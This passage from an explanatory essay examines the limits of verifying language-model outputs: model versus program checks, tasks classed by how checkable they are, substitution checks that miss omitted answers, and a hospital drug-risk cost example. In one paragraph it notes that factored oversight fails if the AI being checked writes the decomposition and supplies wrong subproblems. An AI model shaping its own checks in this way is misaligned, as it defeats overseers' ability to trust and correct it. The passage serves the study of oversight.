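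*Graph of Verification* used a language model to check even additions, which a calculator would have checked perfectly with almost no computation. That was a fair way to study language models as checkers, but much of the gain from finer steps would disappear with a more reliable way of checking them. The Hanoi system did use a program for one check, rejecting any answer in which the 20 disks did not each appear exactly once. A similar count would catch the missing pieces in Checkers Jumping, where Pushkin and Abbé deliberately ruled out outside tools. The system could then query the model until it produced a complete row, although a complete row can still be wrong.

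The available evidence also limits how much checking can achieve. *DIANOIA* (2026) sorts tasks by the kind of check they allow. For some programming tasks, a system can run the code to see whether it works. For mathematics problems, it can make only a partial check, and for many open questions it has only the models' own signals. Step 3 is close to this last group unless somebody collects new evidence.

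Even a check with a firm basis may cover only what someone proposed. Yin's example is checking solutions to an equation by substitution. If a model answers that x² = 9 has the solution x = 3, substitution confirms it, and no finer check of that line will reveal that −3 is missing. The hospital's step 5 has the same weakness. A pharmacist can confirm every entry on a list of possible drug interactions, but she still won't know whether the list is complete.

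Yin also reports a checker that judged all 42 of its test cases correctly but still failed in use, because the language model it was supposed to check had given it the wrong subproblems. In factored oversight, this could happen whenever the AI system being checked also writes the decomposition.

A better basis for an answer usually has a high fixed cost, so the stakes have to justify it. By the committee's earlier guesses, the risk of a wrong "no" to step 3 amounts to an expected loss of €3.6 million. Suppose measuring drug B in the blood of 40 patients with weak kidneys would cost €100,000. It would pay for itself if it corrected more than about 3% of such wrong answers. Splitting step 3 into ten smaller questions for the same doctor would cost far less, but she would base all ten answers on the same belief about heart drugs.
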